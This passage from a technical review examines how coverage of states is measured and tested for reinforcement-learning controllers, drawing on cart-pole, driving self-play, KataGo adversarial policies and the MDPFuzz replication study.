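- *k-multisection state coverage* splits the ranges into equal sections and gives the share of sections that the tests enter.
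- *State boundary coverage* measures whether the tests reach the edges of the ranges.
- *Action boundary coverage* and *k-multisection action coverage* do the same for the policy's outputs.
- *State-action coverage* is the number of distinct state-action pairs in the tests, divided by the number of possible pairs.
- *Optimized state coverage* counts sections of single variables, of pairs of variables, or of larger groups.

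Measured coverage depends heavily on whether engineers count variables singly or in pairs. In the cart-pole example with 8 bands of position and 12 bands of angle, training entered every band of both variables, so coverage of each was 100%. Coverage of the pair was only 67%, because the pole never leaned more than 4° while the cart was on the outer track.

Coverage can be much higher when each variable is measured separately than when variables are measured together. Suppose a driving controller's state has two variables, its speed and its distance from the car in front, each scaled to run from 0 to 1 and split into ten sections. In training, the two always rise together, so the visited states lie along the diagonal of a 10 by 10 grid. Coverage is 100% for each variable separately, because the visits enter all ten of its sections, but 10% for the pair, because they enter only ten of the 100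 cells. The 90 empty cells include high speed at a short distance, where a crash is most likely.

The width of the sections also changes the score. The table compares the diagonal with two other invented logs on the same two variables. One has 25 visits spaced evenly over the whole square, and the other has 10,000 visits spaced evenly over the quarter where both variables are below 0.5.

| Grid | Diagonal | 25 visits across the square | 10,000 visits in one quarter |
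|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 50% | 100% | 25% |
| 5 × 5 | 20% | 100% | 36% |
| 10 × 10 | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| 100 × 100 | 1% | 0.25% | 25% |

One training run might visit 25 evenly spaced points in a two-dimensional state space, while another densely fills one quarter of the space. On a 5 by 5 grid, the first run scores 100% coverage and the second scores much lower. On a 10 by 10 grid they tie, and on a 100 by 100 grid the second scores a hundred times higher. Bin width can therefore decide which run looks better, so a coverage percentage means little unless the bin width is reported with it.

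By the grid argument, cells should be narrow enough that the safety margin at a tested state is sufficient to show that the rest of its cell is safe. Wider cells give a higher score, but one visit is then weaker evidence about the rest of the cell. Engineers who don't know L, the limit on how fast the margin can change, can at least report the score at several widths.

A trained policy usually picks the same action every time it is in the same state, which limits the state-action coverage that tests can reach. With 96 cart-pole cells and two actions, there are 192 pairs. Tests of such a policy can cover only about half of them, plus a few more in cells where the policy switches from one push to the other, so a score near 50% would be close to the maximum. The score can go much higher during training, when the algorithm also tries random actions.

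*Neetyabhas* (2026), which trains agents to choose public policies in a simulated society, measured coverage of states and of state-action pairs over 750 exploration episodes. Two algorithms with added uncertainty in both states and actions covered the most states. A different pair, one of them an unmodified standard algorithm, covered the most state-action pairs. The paper states that higher coverage in training improves performance, but it reports similar average rewards for all its algorithms, which hardly supports that claim.

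### Combinations of more than two variables

Pair coverage is the two-variable case of combinatorial coverage, a measure that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long promoted for conventional software. A t-way measure takes every group of t variables and gives the share of their possible value combinations that appear in at least one test. *An adaptive pairwise testing algorithm based on deep reinforcement learning*, by Wen, Mao and colleagues, defines pairwise testing as the search for the smallest set of tests that covers every pair.

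Pairwise coverage needs relatively few tests because each test covers several combinations at once. Cart-pole has four variables, and so six pairs of variables. With ten sections per variable, there are 600 pairwise combinations, and each starting state covers six of them. A well-chosen set of 100 starting states can cover all 600, whereas covering every cell takes 10,000 starting states.

The same 100 starts cover only 400 of the 4,000 three-way combinations (10%) and 1% of the full cells. Suppose the policy drops the pole only when the cart is near the right end and moving right, with the pole leaning right. If this three-variable failure occurs in just one three-way combination, a 100-start set with full pairwise coverage has about a one-in-ten chance of including it. Pairwise coverage is efficient if failures depend on one or two variables, but in a feedback controller, position, speed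 and angle all act together.

None of this works directly on camera images, because the variables are pixels and most combinations of pixel values are noise. Guo and colleagues describe Input Distribution Coverage, which trains a second network to compress images into a few learned features. It divides the features into sections and applies combinatorial coverage to them, after filtering out inputs unlike the training data. The filter removes nonsense images, but it could also remove unusual scenes that occur in service.

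### Measures without cells

Some coverage measures for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches such as a thermostat turning on, need no bin width. Dang and Nahhal (2009), in *Coverage-guided test generation for continuous and hybrid systems*, defined test coverage by star discrepancy, a statistical measure of how evenly points fill a box. They also used it to steer new tests towards parts of the system's behaviour that earlier tests had covered poorly.

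Dang (2018) gives the formula. For k points in a box B, take any smaller box J and compute

| (points in J)/k − volume(J)/volume(B) |.

The star discrepancy is the largest difference between the fraction of points that fall in a box J and the fraction of B's volume that J occupies, taken over all boxes J within B that share its lower corner. It is near 0 for evenly spread points and near 1 for points bunched in one place. For 100 points, Dang gives values of 0.1 for ordinary pseudo-random sampling, 0.05 for the Halton sequence and 0.048 for the Faure sequence. Both sequences are generated by formulas designed to spread points evenly.

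For the three logs in the table, the star discrepancy is 0.19 for the 25 spaced visits, 0.25 for the diagonal and 0.75 for the packed quarter. The 0.75 comes from choosing J as the packed quarter, which holds all of the points and a quarter of the volume. The measure's dependence on the lower corner is a drawback. If the 10,000 visits filled the opposite quarter, where both variables are above 0.5, the discrepancy would be 0.5, although the uncovered area would be the same.

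Extra visits can also make star discrepancy worse. If engineers add the 10,000 visits in the quarter to the 25 spaced visits, the combined log covers everything that either set covered, but its discrepancy rises to about 0.75 because nearly all of the points are in one corner. Star discrepancy measures evenness, and a log can be very uneven without leaving any large region empty.

Adimoolam, Dang and colleagues (2017), in *Classification and Coverage-Based Falsification for Embedded Control Systems*, describe dispersion as an indication of the size of the largest unexplored areas. It can be defined as the greatest distance from any point in the state space to the nearest visited state. This is 0.14 for the 25 spaced visits and 0.71 for both the diagonal and the packed quarter, and additional visits can never increase it. Dispersion equals the distance h in the grid argument, so of all these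 measures it has the most direct connection to a guarantee. Its drawback is that the most remote point alone determines the value, even if no policy could reach it.

Entropy accounts for how often each state occurs, and it is high when visits are spread widely and evenly. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) estimated it from 50,500 states per training run, using the distance between each state and its fourth-nearest neighbour in the log, since larger distances mean more spread-out visits. For each task, the paper standardised the states of every method with the same reference mean and standard deviation so that all the scores refer to the same axes, a safeguard that APC lacks.

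The paper's new training method showed no consistent gain in state entropy over a standard algorithm, and the paper does not settle whether the method widens coverage. The paper mainly studies randomness in the policy's actions, which is easy to mistake for coverage. A controller that pushes a cart left and right at random can have very high action entropy while the cart stays near the middle, because the pushes largely cancel out.

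Some automated testing tools include their own measures of novelty. To guide their searches, MDPFuzz uses a model of how densely earlier tests visited each region, and CureFuzz uses a neural network whose prediction errors tend to be larger in unfamiliar states.

### What counts as 100%

Any percentage needs a total, and engineers rarely know the ideal one, which is the set of states that can occur in service. A common substitute is what the policy saw in training. *DeepCruiser* (2018) did this for recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. It groups the network's internal states into abstract states and defines

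basic state coverage = (abstract states visited in both training and testing) / (abstract states visited in training).

A companion measure, k-step state boundary coverage, applies to the abstract states that lie outside the training region but at most k steps from it. It is the share of those states that testing reached.

In the cart-pole example, testing visited 16 of the 64 cells visited in training, so the basic measure is 25%. This is higher than the 17% test coverage of the whole grid because the basic measure excludes the 32 cells that training missed. If testing had visited all 64 cells, the basic measure would be 100% even if those 32 remained untested. The boundary measure would show part of this gap, because 20 of the 32 cells share a side with a cell visited in training and testing reached none of those 20.

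The criteria of Shi and colleagues are stricter because they combine the full training ranges of all the variables. Training reached every position and every angle, so the 32 cells still count toward the total. But a value outside a training range cannot count as missing. If the track in service is longer than the track in training, none of these measures will include the extra length. Training coverage and test coverage can therefore both be complete, as defined, for a controller that will meet unfamiliar states as soon as it enters service.

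Counting every conceivable cell has the opposite fault, because it includes cells the system cannot reach. For example, a cart at the far left of the track cannot be moving right at high speed, because it has had no room to accelerate, so some cells of a four-variable grid will stay empty however long testing lasts. Adimoolam and colleagues point out that a search guided by state coverage can waste a great deal of time on such regions, and that testers of industrial systems may have trouble even obtaining the state.

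They instead measure coverage of the input signals that the tester applies, such as the timing and strength of pushes on a cart. Testers fully control these signals, so they can reach every cell. But covering the inputs does not guarantee covering the states, because a policy that corrects disturbances well can turn a wide variety of pushes into a narrow set of states close to vertical.

Because the number of input cells can be astronomical, Adimoolam and colleagues use a logarithmic score,

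cell occupancy = log(occupied cells) / log(all cells).

The logarithmic score never falls when tests are added, whereas APC and a score based on star discrepancy can. It is also easier to read than a plain percentage. With a million occupied cells out of 10²⁰, the plain percentage is 0.000000000001% and the logarithmic score is 30%.

Reading the score as an ordinary percentage can mislead. The diagonal scores 50% at every bin width, since log n is half of log n². The packed quarter scores 70% on a 10 by 10 grid and 85% on a 100 by 100 grid, though three-quarters of the square is empty in both cases. A reader used to ordinary percentages would take 85% to mean that little was missing.

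Adimoolam and colleagues prove that a search will find a failure after finitely many tests if the system responds continuously to its inputs, the failing inputs include a ball of some radius, the cells in their measure are small enough, and the search is certain to keep entering new ones. At least one cell then lies entirely inside the ball, and the search must eventually enter it. The proof gives no useful limit on how many tests this takes, and it does not apply to a failure confined to a single point or a line.

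### Weighting states by how much the policy uses them

A cell count treats a state that the policy needs constantly and one that it needs once a year alike. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes diagnostics that do not. They start from a weight w for each logged state-action pair, which is how much more often the policy under evaluation would produce that pair than the policy that collected the log. The effective sample size is then

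ESS = (Σw)² / Σw².

If 100 samples have equal weights, the ESS is 100. If one sample has a weight of 50 and the other 99 have weights of 0.5, the ESS is about 4, because the estimate depends almost entirely on that one sample. The paper also checks the largest weights and the leverage scores, which are high when the log has little variation in a direction that matters to the estimate.

In the paper's worked example, a policy that moves at random collects 5,000 episodes of up to 30 steps in a 10 by 10 grid world, or as many as 150,000 steps for 100 cells. The log still fails the checks for a new candidate policy because a few state-action pairs carry most of the weight, a problem that a map of visited cells would give little sign of. The candidate policy, with some random actions mixed in, then collects 200 more episodes. With these added, the smallest ESS triples to 312, the high end of the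 weights drops by four-fifths to 21, and the log passes.

These diagnostics fit the theory better than a cell count does, since the weights estimate the density ratio that the theorems use. But like the measures based on training data, they don't detect missing regions. The formula adds up weights only for pairs in the log, so a pair that never occurred contributes nothing to the ESS. Engineers need a separate check for missing regions, such as an ordinary map of visited cells.

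### Neuron coverage

Other measures use activity inside the network rather than the state. Guo and colleagues trace them to DeepXplore, a 2017 tool modelled on software testing, where testers count how many lines of code their tests have run. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons, the network's small computing units, whose output exceeds a threshold such as 0.5 in at least one test.

Later coverage criteria measure neuron activity in more detail. DeepGauge records the range of each neuron's output during training, splits that range into k sections, and counts the sections that tests reach. It counts outputs outside the range separately. Surprise coverage measures how far each test's pattern of neuron outputs lies from the training patterns, and is higher when a set of tests includes many different distances. For neural controllers, FalsifyAI adds criteria that account for time, one of which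 counts only neurons that stay active for a set duration.

Neuron coverage is practical because the total number of neurons is known exactly, engineers don't have to choose state variables, and the method works as well for camera images as for a state described by four numbers. However, it measures state coverage only loosely, because one neuron responds to a great many states. A few varied states can therefore activate most of a network while almost all of the state space remains unvisited.

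In *Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2020) examined how neuron coverage relates to reward in the mountain car task. A car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley to climb the hill on the right within 200 steps. They took two existing networks with different architectures and trained each in five rounds of 1,000 episodes. For every training episode that reached the goal, they ran 20 test episodes.

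| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of neurons activated over training | 95% | 86% |
| Test episodes | 37,260 | 74,240 |
| Test episodes that reached the goal | 42% | 77% |
| Correlation of neuron coverage with reward | −0.06 | −0.56 |

Network A had the higher coverage in training and the lower success rate in testing, but this is weak evidence because the networks also differ in size and input. The correlations within each network are better evidence, and neither is positive. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that wide exploration activates many neurons but also involves many actions that do not help reach the goal. They conclude that neuron coverage is not sufficient to judge the design of such a network.

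Episode length may also explain some of the contrast between Trujillo's result and Kusari's. Mountain car deducts a point for almost every step, so good episodes are short, while good episodes in cart-pole are long. Any measure that grows with the number of steps will therefore tend to fall as reward rises in mountain car and to rise with reward in cart-pole. This is also a reason not to judge coverage measures by their correlation with reward. For assurance, they have to show where failures might remain undetected.

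Guo and colleagues link a slight dip in publications on coverage-guided testing in 2021 to growing doubts about whether the existing criteria were reliable. In *Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL*, Tappler and Lorber later compared neuron coverage with the failures detected in an agent that plays Super Mario Bros. They learned a Markov decision process that models the game and used it to select test cases. Their more intelligent selection methods detected more failures but did not necessarily produce high neuron coverage, so a tester aiming for a high share of active neurons could have missed some of the most useful tests.

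## Experiments that widen the states seen in training

A direct test of training coverage would compare two controllers trained with the same algorithm, reward and number of steps, one of which visited more of the state space during training. Engineers would run both in states that neither had visited and count the failures. Each experiment below differs from this design in some way. Most report reward or success rates, and only the driving studies count collisions.

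### Exploring more widely

In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) studied an agent that has to walk to a goal in a grid of four connected rooms. They trained it on 200 combinations of starting position, goal and doorways, and tested it on 200 others whose doorways and goals matched no training combination, so it could not have met any of the test states during training. They gave every method the same number of simulator steps and repeated each one 20 times.

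The baseline was a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard algorithm that learns the estimates Q(s, a) with a neural network. One variant received a much larger bonus for trying rare actions, and another kept exploring throughout training. A third, Explore-Go, began every episode with pure exploration for a random number of steps. A normal episode then started from the state it had reached, and the network learned only from this normal part.

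The variant that never stopped exploring tried a larger share of the possible state-action pairs than Explore-Go but performed worse in the new layouts. The variant with the larger bonus also performed worse than Explore-Go. Weltevrede and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate value estimates. Each estimate depends on the estimate for the next state, but an exploring agent often reaches an unusual state and then takes another unusual action, so the data don't include the result of the action the policy would have chosen there. Explore-Go lets the policy act from the unusual state onwards. The four rooms are small enough that the correct values can be computed exactly, and Explore-Go's estimates were closer to those values.

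Visiting extra states in old layouts can help an agent in new ones by reducing at least one kind of overfitting. The paper illustrates this with a smaller task, in which an agent starts at one of the four ends of a cross and has to reach the centre. Each of the four training versions has its own starting end and background colour. If the agent trains only on the best routes, the colour predicts the correct move perfectly, and the network can learn to rely on it. If the agent also visits the other three ends in every version, the colour no longer predicts the correct move. A standard agent solved all four versions but failed when the background was a new colour, whereas an Explore-Go agent succeeded.

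The four-room experiment does not isolate coverage, as Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge, because Explore-Go changes the starting states, the variety of the data and the accuracy of the estimates all at once. It learned from fewer steps than the baseline, so its benefit did not come from more data. The benefit is also not universal. An earlier paper, *Explore-Go* (2024), found mixed results on Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. All of these results concern reward.

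Work on fixed logs had already suggested that the value of coverage depends on the algorithm. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Schweighofer et al., 2022) scored logs by the average return of their episodes and by their number of distinct state-action pairs. Algorithms of the DQN family needed many distinct pairs to find a good policy. Algorithms that keep the policy close to the logged behaviour could also do well on a narrower log if its episodes had high returns. This study, too, judged the learned policies only by return.

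### Choosing where episodes begin

Kusari raised reward in cart-pole by starting training episodes from states in a tree, and Reda and colleagues' walker coped far better with unusual poses after training on them. Neither result shows whether the number of states visited matters, or only which states are visited.

*Testing and Symbolic Analysis For Reinforcement Learning* (Ghaffari, 2024) provides some evidence on widening the states seen in training. Its method, SymSeed, uses symbolic execution to work out which states would send a simulator's code down each of its possible paths. Each path has a condition on the state, such as a cart having passed a certain point. For each condition, a solver finds one state that satisfies it, and SymSeed makes small random changes to that state to produce more starting states.

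In the test task, a car has to build up momentum to climb two steep slopes. Baseline episodes started from states drawn uniformly at random from the whole state space. Ghaffari replaced between 10% and 100% of those starts with SymSeed's and counted the distinct states visited over 100,000 episodes.

| Share of starts from SymSeed | Distinct states visited |
|---|---|
| 0% | 159,028 |
| 20% | 194,564 |
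| 50% | 177,352 |
| 70% | 109,722 |
| 100% | 145,279 |

When all starts came from SymSeed, training visited 9% fewer states than the baseline but earned a higher reward. Training visited more states than the baseline with half of the ten mixtures and fewer with the other half, and the success rate did not rise or fall steadily with the share of SymSeed starts. This suggests that which states training visited mattered more than how many. The state counts come from a method that learns a table of values instead of a neural network, although SymSeed also raised the reward of three deep learning algorithms. Ghaffari did not measure safety violations.

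SymSeed depends on how the simulator is written. Ghaffari notes that the code for cart-pole branches only when an episode ends, which makes a related method based on the same analysis perform poorly there. The code has no separate path for a pole leaning 8° on the outer track, though a policy may well need practice in that state.

Training episodes can also start from states where the policy is known to do badly. In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, Eniser, Lin and colleagues first generated 500 or 1,000 pairs of states in which one state is easier than the other, for instance because it has fewer obstacles. They counted the easier state as a bug if the policy received less reward from it than from the harder one in every repeated run. At regular intervals, they tested the policy on all the pairs and then started some later training episodes from the bugs they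 had found.

Eniser and colleagues compared training from bugs with ordinary training on six simulated tasks, with five runs of each. They matched policies by reward so that differences in overall performance would not distort the bug counts. The number of bugs fell clearly in a moon-landing task and a highway task, and slightly in two grid worlds. Results were mixed for a two-legged walker and for a road intersection, where policies in one band of reward had more bugs than under ordinary training. Training from bugs also made high-reward policies somewhat less common. Eniser and colleagues suspect that in unstable tasks the policy forgets how to act from its normal starting states while it trains on the bugs.

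The main weakness for assurance is that the final bug counts use the same pool of states that supplied the training starts. A policy could do well on that count by learning the listed states without improving on similar ones. Testing on a second pool, kept out of training, would have shown whether this happened. A bug here means that the policy earned less reward than it should have, which need not involve a crash.

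### More road scenes for the same amount of driving

An experiment by Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, comes closest to the ideal test. They trained driving policies by self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the vehicles in a simulated scene and learn from each other's behaviour. Each scene took its road layout, starting positions and destinations from nine seconds of recorded traffic. They varied the number of training scenes from 10 to 50,000 and kept the reward the same: +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The paper's self-play runs lasted 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. With 10 scenes, that is about two billion steps per scene.

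They then tested the policies on scenes left out of training, with the other vehicles following their recorded paths. The table shows the share of runs with an at-fault collision, in which the policy's car drove into a vehicle ahead of it. It covers the 200 held-out scenes in which the recorded paths crossed most often, with ten runs in each. Some policies also had a penalty for acting unlike a model of human driving, which Cornelisse and colleagues had fitted to 30 minutes of recordings.

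| Training scenes | At-fault collisions, no human data | At-fault collisions, 30 minutes of human data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% |

This is strong evidence that variety in training reduces failures in new situations, because neither extra practice nor a different reward can explain a tenfold drop. On ordinary held-out scenes, at-fault collisions for policies trained with the human data fell even further, from 14% to 0.7%. But the number of scenes is only a proxy for coverage, because nobody measured which states the policies visited. A larger set of scenes also probably includes more of the difficult ones.

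The improvement stops at 10,000 scenes. The small rise after that may be chance, since the paper lists only one random seed for training. The plateau may occur because the recordings are short and, as Cornelisse and colleagues note, contain few close interactions between vehicles. If so, another 40,000 scenes would add many new roads but few new conflicts.

The human data improved safety without any new scenes. Among policies trained on the full range of scenes, 30 minutes of human data cut the at-fault collision rate in ordinary held-out scenes from 2.1% to 0.7%. The remaining collisions were also milder. For a policy trained with human data, 2.0% of them changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with 23.3% without it. The policies without human data drove very fast and squeezed through narrow gaps, so at least part of their problem was how they behaved on familiar kinds of road.

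Coverage also needs to include the behaviour of other drivers. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies with recorded vehicles instead of copies of the policy. These policies had at-fault collision rates of 0.2–0.3% among recorded vehicles but 0.8–1.2% among copies of themselves. A map of positions and speeds would not show which kind of vehicle a policy had trained with.

### Randomised simulators

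Engineers can also vary the simulated physics through domain randomisation, which draws properties such as friction, mass and motor strength at random for each episode. The training data then covers a range of values for each property instead of the single value in a fixed simulator, and engineers hope that the real machine's values fall within those ranges.

OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) tested the idea on a physical robot hand that had to turn a block to one target orientation after another. All the training took place in simulation. In ten trials on the real hand, a policy trained with every kind of variation reached a median of 13 targets in a row before it dropped the block or got stuck. A policy trained with no variation reached a median of zero, and one trained without the variation in physical properties reached two. But the policy trained with every kind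 of variation needed roughly 100 years of simulated experience to reach a level in simulation that took about three years without variation.

In driving, a smaller range of variation helped policies transfer to a different simulator. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, multiplied each simulated car's steering and acceleration by factors between 0.9 and 1.1, without giving the policy the values. They then moved the policies to CARLA, a driving simulator with more complicated vehicle dynamics, where those trained without this variation steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress. Because both environments were simulated, the result does not show that the same range would be wide enough for a real car.

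### Coverage through sheer volume

The largest experiment of this kind used Gigaflow, a driving simulator built at Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it to train one policy over 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), which trains policies to drive from camera images, makes the general case for self-play, arguing that its state coverage grows directly with computing power, whereas recorded human driving is expensive to extend.

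The roads themselves were not very varied. Gigaflow had eight synthetic maps with 136 km of road in total, which it stretched, skewed and mirrored to make 128 variants. On average, the policy drove each kilometre of the original maps about 12 million times. Most of the variety came from the traffic:

- Each scene held up to 150 road users, from pedestrian-sized to seven metres long, with different acceleration and steering responses.
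- Each driver had its own reward weights, so some were cautious, some ran red lights and a few drove against the traffic.
- Up to 5% of drivers sometimes failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked hard at random.
- Traffic lights changed at random intervals, and in a fifth of episodes none of them worked.

The amount of training still mattered in a test where several lanes of traffic had to merge into one around an obstruction. After 10 billion steps, cars in the far lane sometimes managed to merge, and after 100 billion all of them did so reliably. The simulator's settings stayed the same throughout, so the improvement came from more training, which could have exposed the policy to rarer states, given it more practice in common ones, or both. The algorithm discarded about 80% of the steps because their outcomes were close to what the network already predicted, so the policy had little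 to learn from them.

The main safety result is an average of more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States. But they measured the policy's figure in their own simulator, with less random noise than in training, more frequent control decisions and every driver set to prioritise safety. The figure therefore measures how safely copies of a careful policy drive among each other, which is much easier than driving on a public road.

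Tests outside that simulator are more informative about unfamiliar states. The policy beat the best previous results on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. In one, based on 44,097 recorded scenes of eight seconds each, it had 187 collisions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed them all and judged that the policy could have avoided only five. They attributed the rest to faults in the benchmark, such as simulated drivers who swerved into the car or scenes that began with a collision. The scenes total about 98 hours of driving, so the five avoidable collisions alone amount to about one every 20 hours. The scenes may be harder than average, but the difference between that rate and one incident every 17.5 years shows how strongly an incident rate depends on the traffic in the test.

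Gigaflow has no comparison run with the same driving distance but less variety, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Its training also left out some kinds of variety. *TerraZero* (2026) lists Gigaflow's purely synthetic maps as a limitation, and Gigaflow's policy received exact positions of nearby vehicles instead of camera images.

Sisask and colleagues tried to build a similar system for Tartu, Estonia, with 436 km of real lanes. They trained one network on 57 years of driving and another on 630. On three sets of CARLA routes, the networks scored between 17 and 30 out of 100, compared with 92 to 99 for Gigaflow. The network with more experience did better on one set, worse on another and about the same on the third. Because the two networks had different designs, this is only weak evidence about the effect of more training.

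Their review of the failures is more useful because it separates missing coverage from other causes. The cars sometimes stopped partway through tight turns even when there was room to finish. Sisask and colleagues suspect that such turns were missing from the Tartu map, which would be a coverage gap. The stop-sign violations, by contrast, occurred because the reward included no penalty for driving past a stop sign.

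Red-light violations were a third case. In 84% of the 110 violations they inspected, the car had crossed the line before the light turned red, which CARLA penalises but the training simulator did not. In the other 16%, the car drove around the line through the oncoming lane, which avoided the penalty in training because the simulator drew each red-light line across the entering lane only. The policy had encountered red lights throughout training but had learned the wrong behaviour, and more visits to the same junctions under the same reward would only have reinforced it.

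### KataGo

The Go program KataGo is the best-known case of a policy that has a large weakness despite enormous experience. It learned from tens of millions of games against itself and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the adversary. Its main strategy is to let KataGo form a ring around a group of the adversary's stones, then slowly surround the ring. KataGo does not react until it is too late to save the ring. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat KataGo without computer help.

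KataGo trained on different board sizes and rules, but its opponents were always versions of itself, and training gave them little incentive to build such rings. Another ten million games of the same kind would have added few positions with these rings. The Gigaflow drivers also shared one network, but their different aims and deliberate lapses produced behaviour that identical careful drivers would not have shown.

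KataGo's developers responded by adding hand-made positions of this type to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that defence, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped the original attack. Newly trained adversaries then won 91% of games against the version trained on hand-made positions, 81% against the version trained in repeated rounds and 78% against the version with the different network. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring. Training on known failures had therefore fixed those positions without teaching KataGo to handle the whole class. The shared pool in Eniser and colleagues' experiment would have hidden this problem.

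Go is an imperfect guide to physical control, mainly because KataGo's opponent was searching for its weaknesses. The adversary steered nearly every game into positions that self-play almost never produced, which makes the concentrability coefficient C very large. Wind and friction are not chosen to exploit a controller's weaknesses, and most drivers try to avoid collisions. Unless someone is deliberately trying to bring a drone down, a 97% loss rate against an adversary is therefore weak evidence of how often the drone would fail in ordinary weather.

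In other respects Go is the easier case. KataGo trained under the exact rules it plays by, with complete information about the board. A simulator only approximates a real robot, and the robot's sensors are noisy, so the robot can also fail in states that its training appeared to cover.

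## Experiments on whether coverage finds failures in testing

Engineers still have to look for failures in a policy that has trained on a wide range of states. Several testing tools do this by steering towards states that earlier tests have not reached. Experiments with these tools usually count how many failures each one finds in a fixed time, whereas an assurance argument depends on what a failure-free test campaign with high coverage implies about undiscovered failures. The experiments are still relevant, because if tests that seek new states find no more failures than tests that ignore coverage, high coverage is a poor reason to believe that few failures remain.

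### How a fuzzer tests a policy

Most of these tools are fuzzers. They test a finished policy from the outside, without looking at its weights, in a loop:

1. Pick a starting state from a pool, which at first holds randomly generated states.
2. Change it slightly, which testers call a mutation.
3. Run an episode from the changed state.
4. If the episode ends in a failure, such as a fall or a collision, save the starting state as a finding.
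5. If it doesn't, decide whether the changed state is promising enough to join the pool.
6. Repeat until the time runs out.

In cart-pole, a fuzzer might change a starting lean of 2.0° to 2.3°. If the pole then swings out to 11° before it recovers, the new start is worth keeping, because another small change could push the pole past 12°. A coverage-guided fuzzer differs at step 5, where it also keeps starts that led to unfamiliar states, even if the policy handled them easily.

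In *MDPFuzz*, Pang, Yuan and Wang (2022) mutate only the start of an episode because a change in the middle could produce a sequence the real system would never go through. They also look for crashes instead of odd-looking actions. To show why, they forced a driving policy to steer hard left or right at random moments in 10-second runs. When they forced one action out of 100, none of the 1,000 runs had a collision. When they forced 50, 11.5% did. A policy can therefore act wrongly in a state without failing, because it often has a chance to recover a moment later.

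### MDPFuzz and its density formula

MDPFuzz, Pang and colleagues' tool, is more likely to mutate starting states where a small change has a large effect on total reward. It measures this sensitivity as |r − r′| / ‖Δs‖, where r and r′ are the episode's total rewards before and after a random change Δs to the starting state. It keeps a mutated starting state if the resulting episode earns less reward than the one before the mutation, or if its sequence of states is unlike those in earlier episodes.

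To judge unfamiliarity, MDPFuzz estimates how densely earlier tests have filled the region around the new sequence:

p(s₀, s₁, …, s_M) = p(s₀) × p(s₀, s₁)/p(s₀) × p(s₁, s₂)/p(s₁) × … × p(s_M−1, s_M)/p(s_M−1).

Each ratio is the density of the next state given the current one. Under the Markov assumption, multiplying the ratios gives the density of the whole sequence, so the tool has to learn only two functions, one for single states and one for pairs of successive states. It represents each as a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves.

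A sequence counts as unfamiliar if its density is below 0.01. In one example from Pang and colleagues, a new sequence has a density of 0.008, so the fuzzer keeps its starting state and updates the two mixtures. The same sequence would then score 0.048, and similar ones would no longer count as unfamiliar. The calculation takes about 0.25 seconds regardless of how many sequences are stored, whereas measuring the distance to each of 1,000 stored sequences took 54 seconds.

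The threshold is less meaningful than it looks. A sequence of 100 states has 99 ratios, whose product is about 12,500 if each is 1.1 and about 0.00003 if each is 0.9. The density also depends on the units, so recording one position in centimetres instead of metres divides the density of a 100-state sequence by 100¹⁰⁰.

Pang and colleagues tested five controllers for 12 hours each. Two drove cars in CARLA, one walked on two legs over rough ground (BipedalWalker), and one moved three agents to landmarks while avoiding collisions (Coop Navi). The fifth, a neural-network version of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, had learned from labelled examples instead of trial and error. On every controller, the fuzzer found more crashes with the unfamiliarity rule than without it. On ACAS Xu, the version without the rule found almost nothing new after four hours, while the full version found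 37 more crashes in the remaining eight. These results looked like good evidence that coverage guidance works.

### The replication

Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, reached the opposite conclusion. They first examined the original code and found several bugs:

- In Coop Navi, the pool stored a link to each starting state instead of a copy. The state changed as the episode ran, so the pool filled up with final states.
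- Also in Coop Navi, the code computed the slightly changed starts for the sensitivity measure but never used them.
- In BipedalWalker, about 20% of mutations changed nothing.

The code also lacked a proper version without coverage for comparison. Pang and colleagues suggested making one by switching off the rule that keeps unfamiliar sequences. Such a version would still spend time computing densities it never uses, so it would run fewer tests than it could. Mazouni and colleagues suspect that the original comparison used such a version.

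They fixed the bugs, removed the density calculation from the comparison version, and reran the experiments. The version without coverage now found more crashes on three of the four tasks, all except CARLA. When they left the Coop Navi bugs in, their results on that task agreed with the original ones, which suggests that the bugs were already present when Pang and colleagues ran their evaluation.

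Mazouni and colleagues then reimplemented MDPFuzz from its published description and tested it on seven tasks, adding cart-pole, a moon-landing game and a taxi game to the original four. Every method got 5,000 tests per run, so the time MDPFuzz spent on coverage no longer put it at a disadvantage. The version without coverage found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz on every task, including 175% more on ACAS Xu and 33% more on CARLA. Both fuzzers beat random testing on six tasks, so the search was useful even without the coverage rule.

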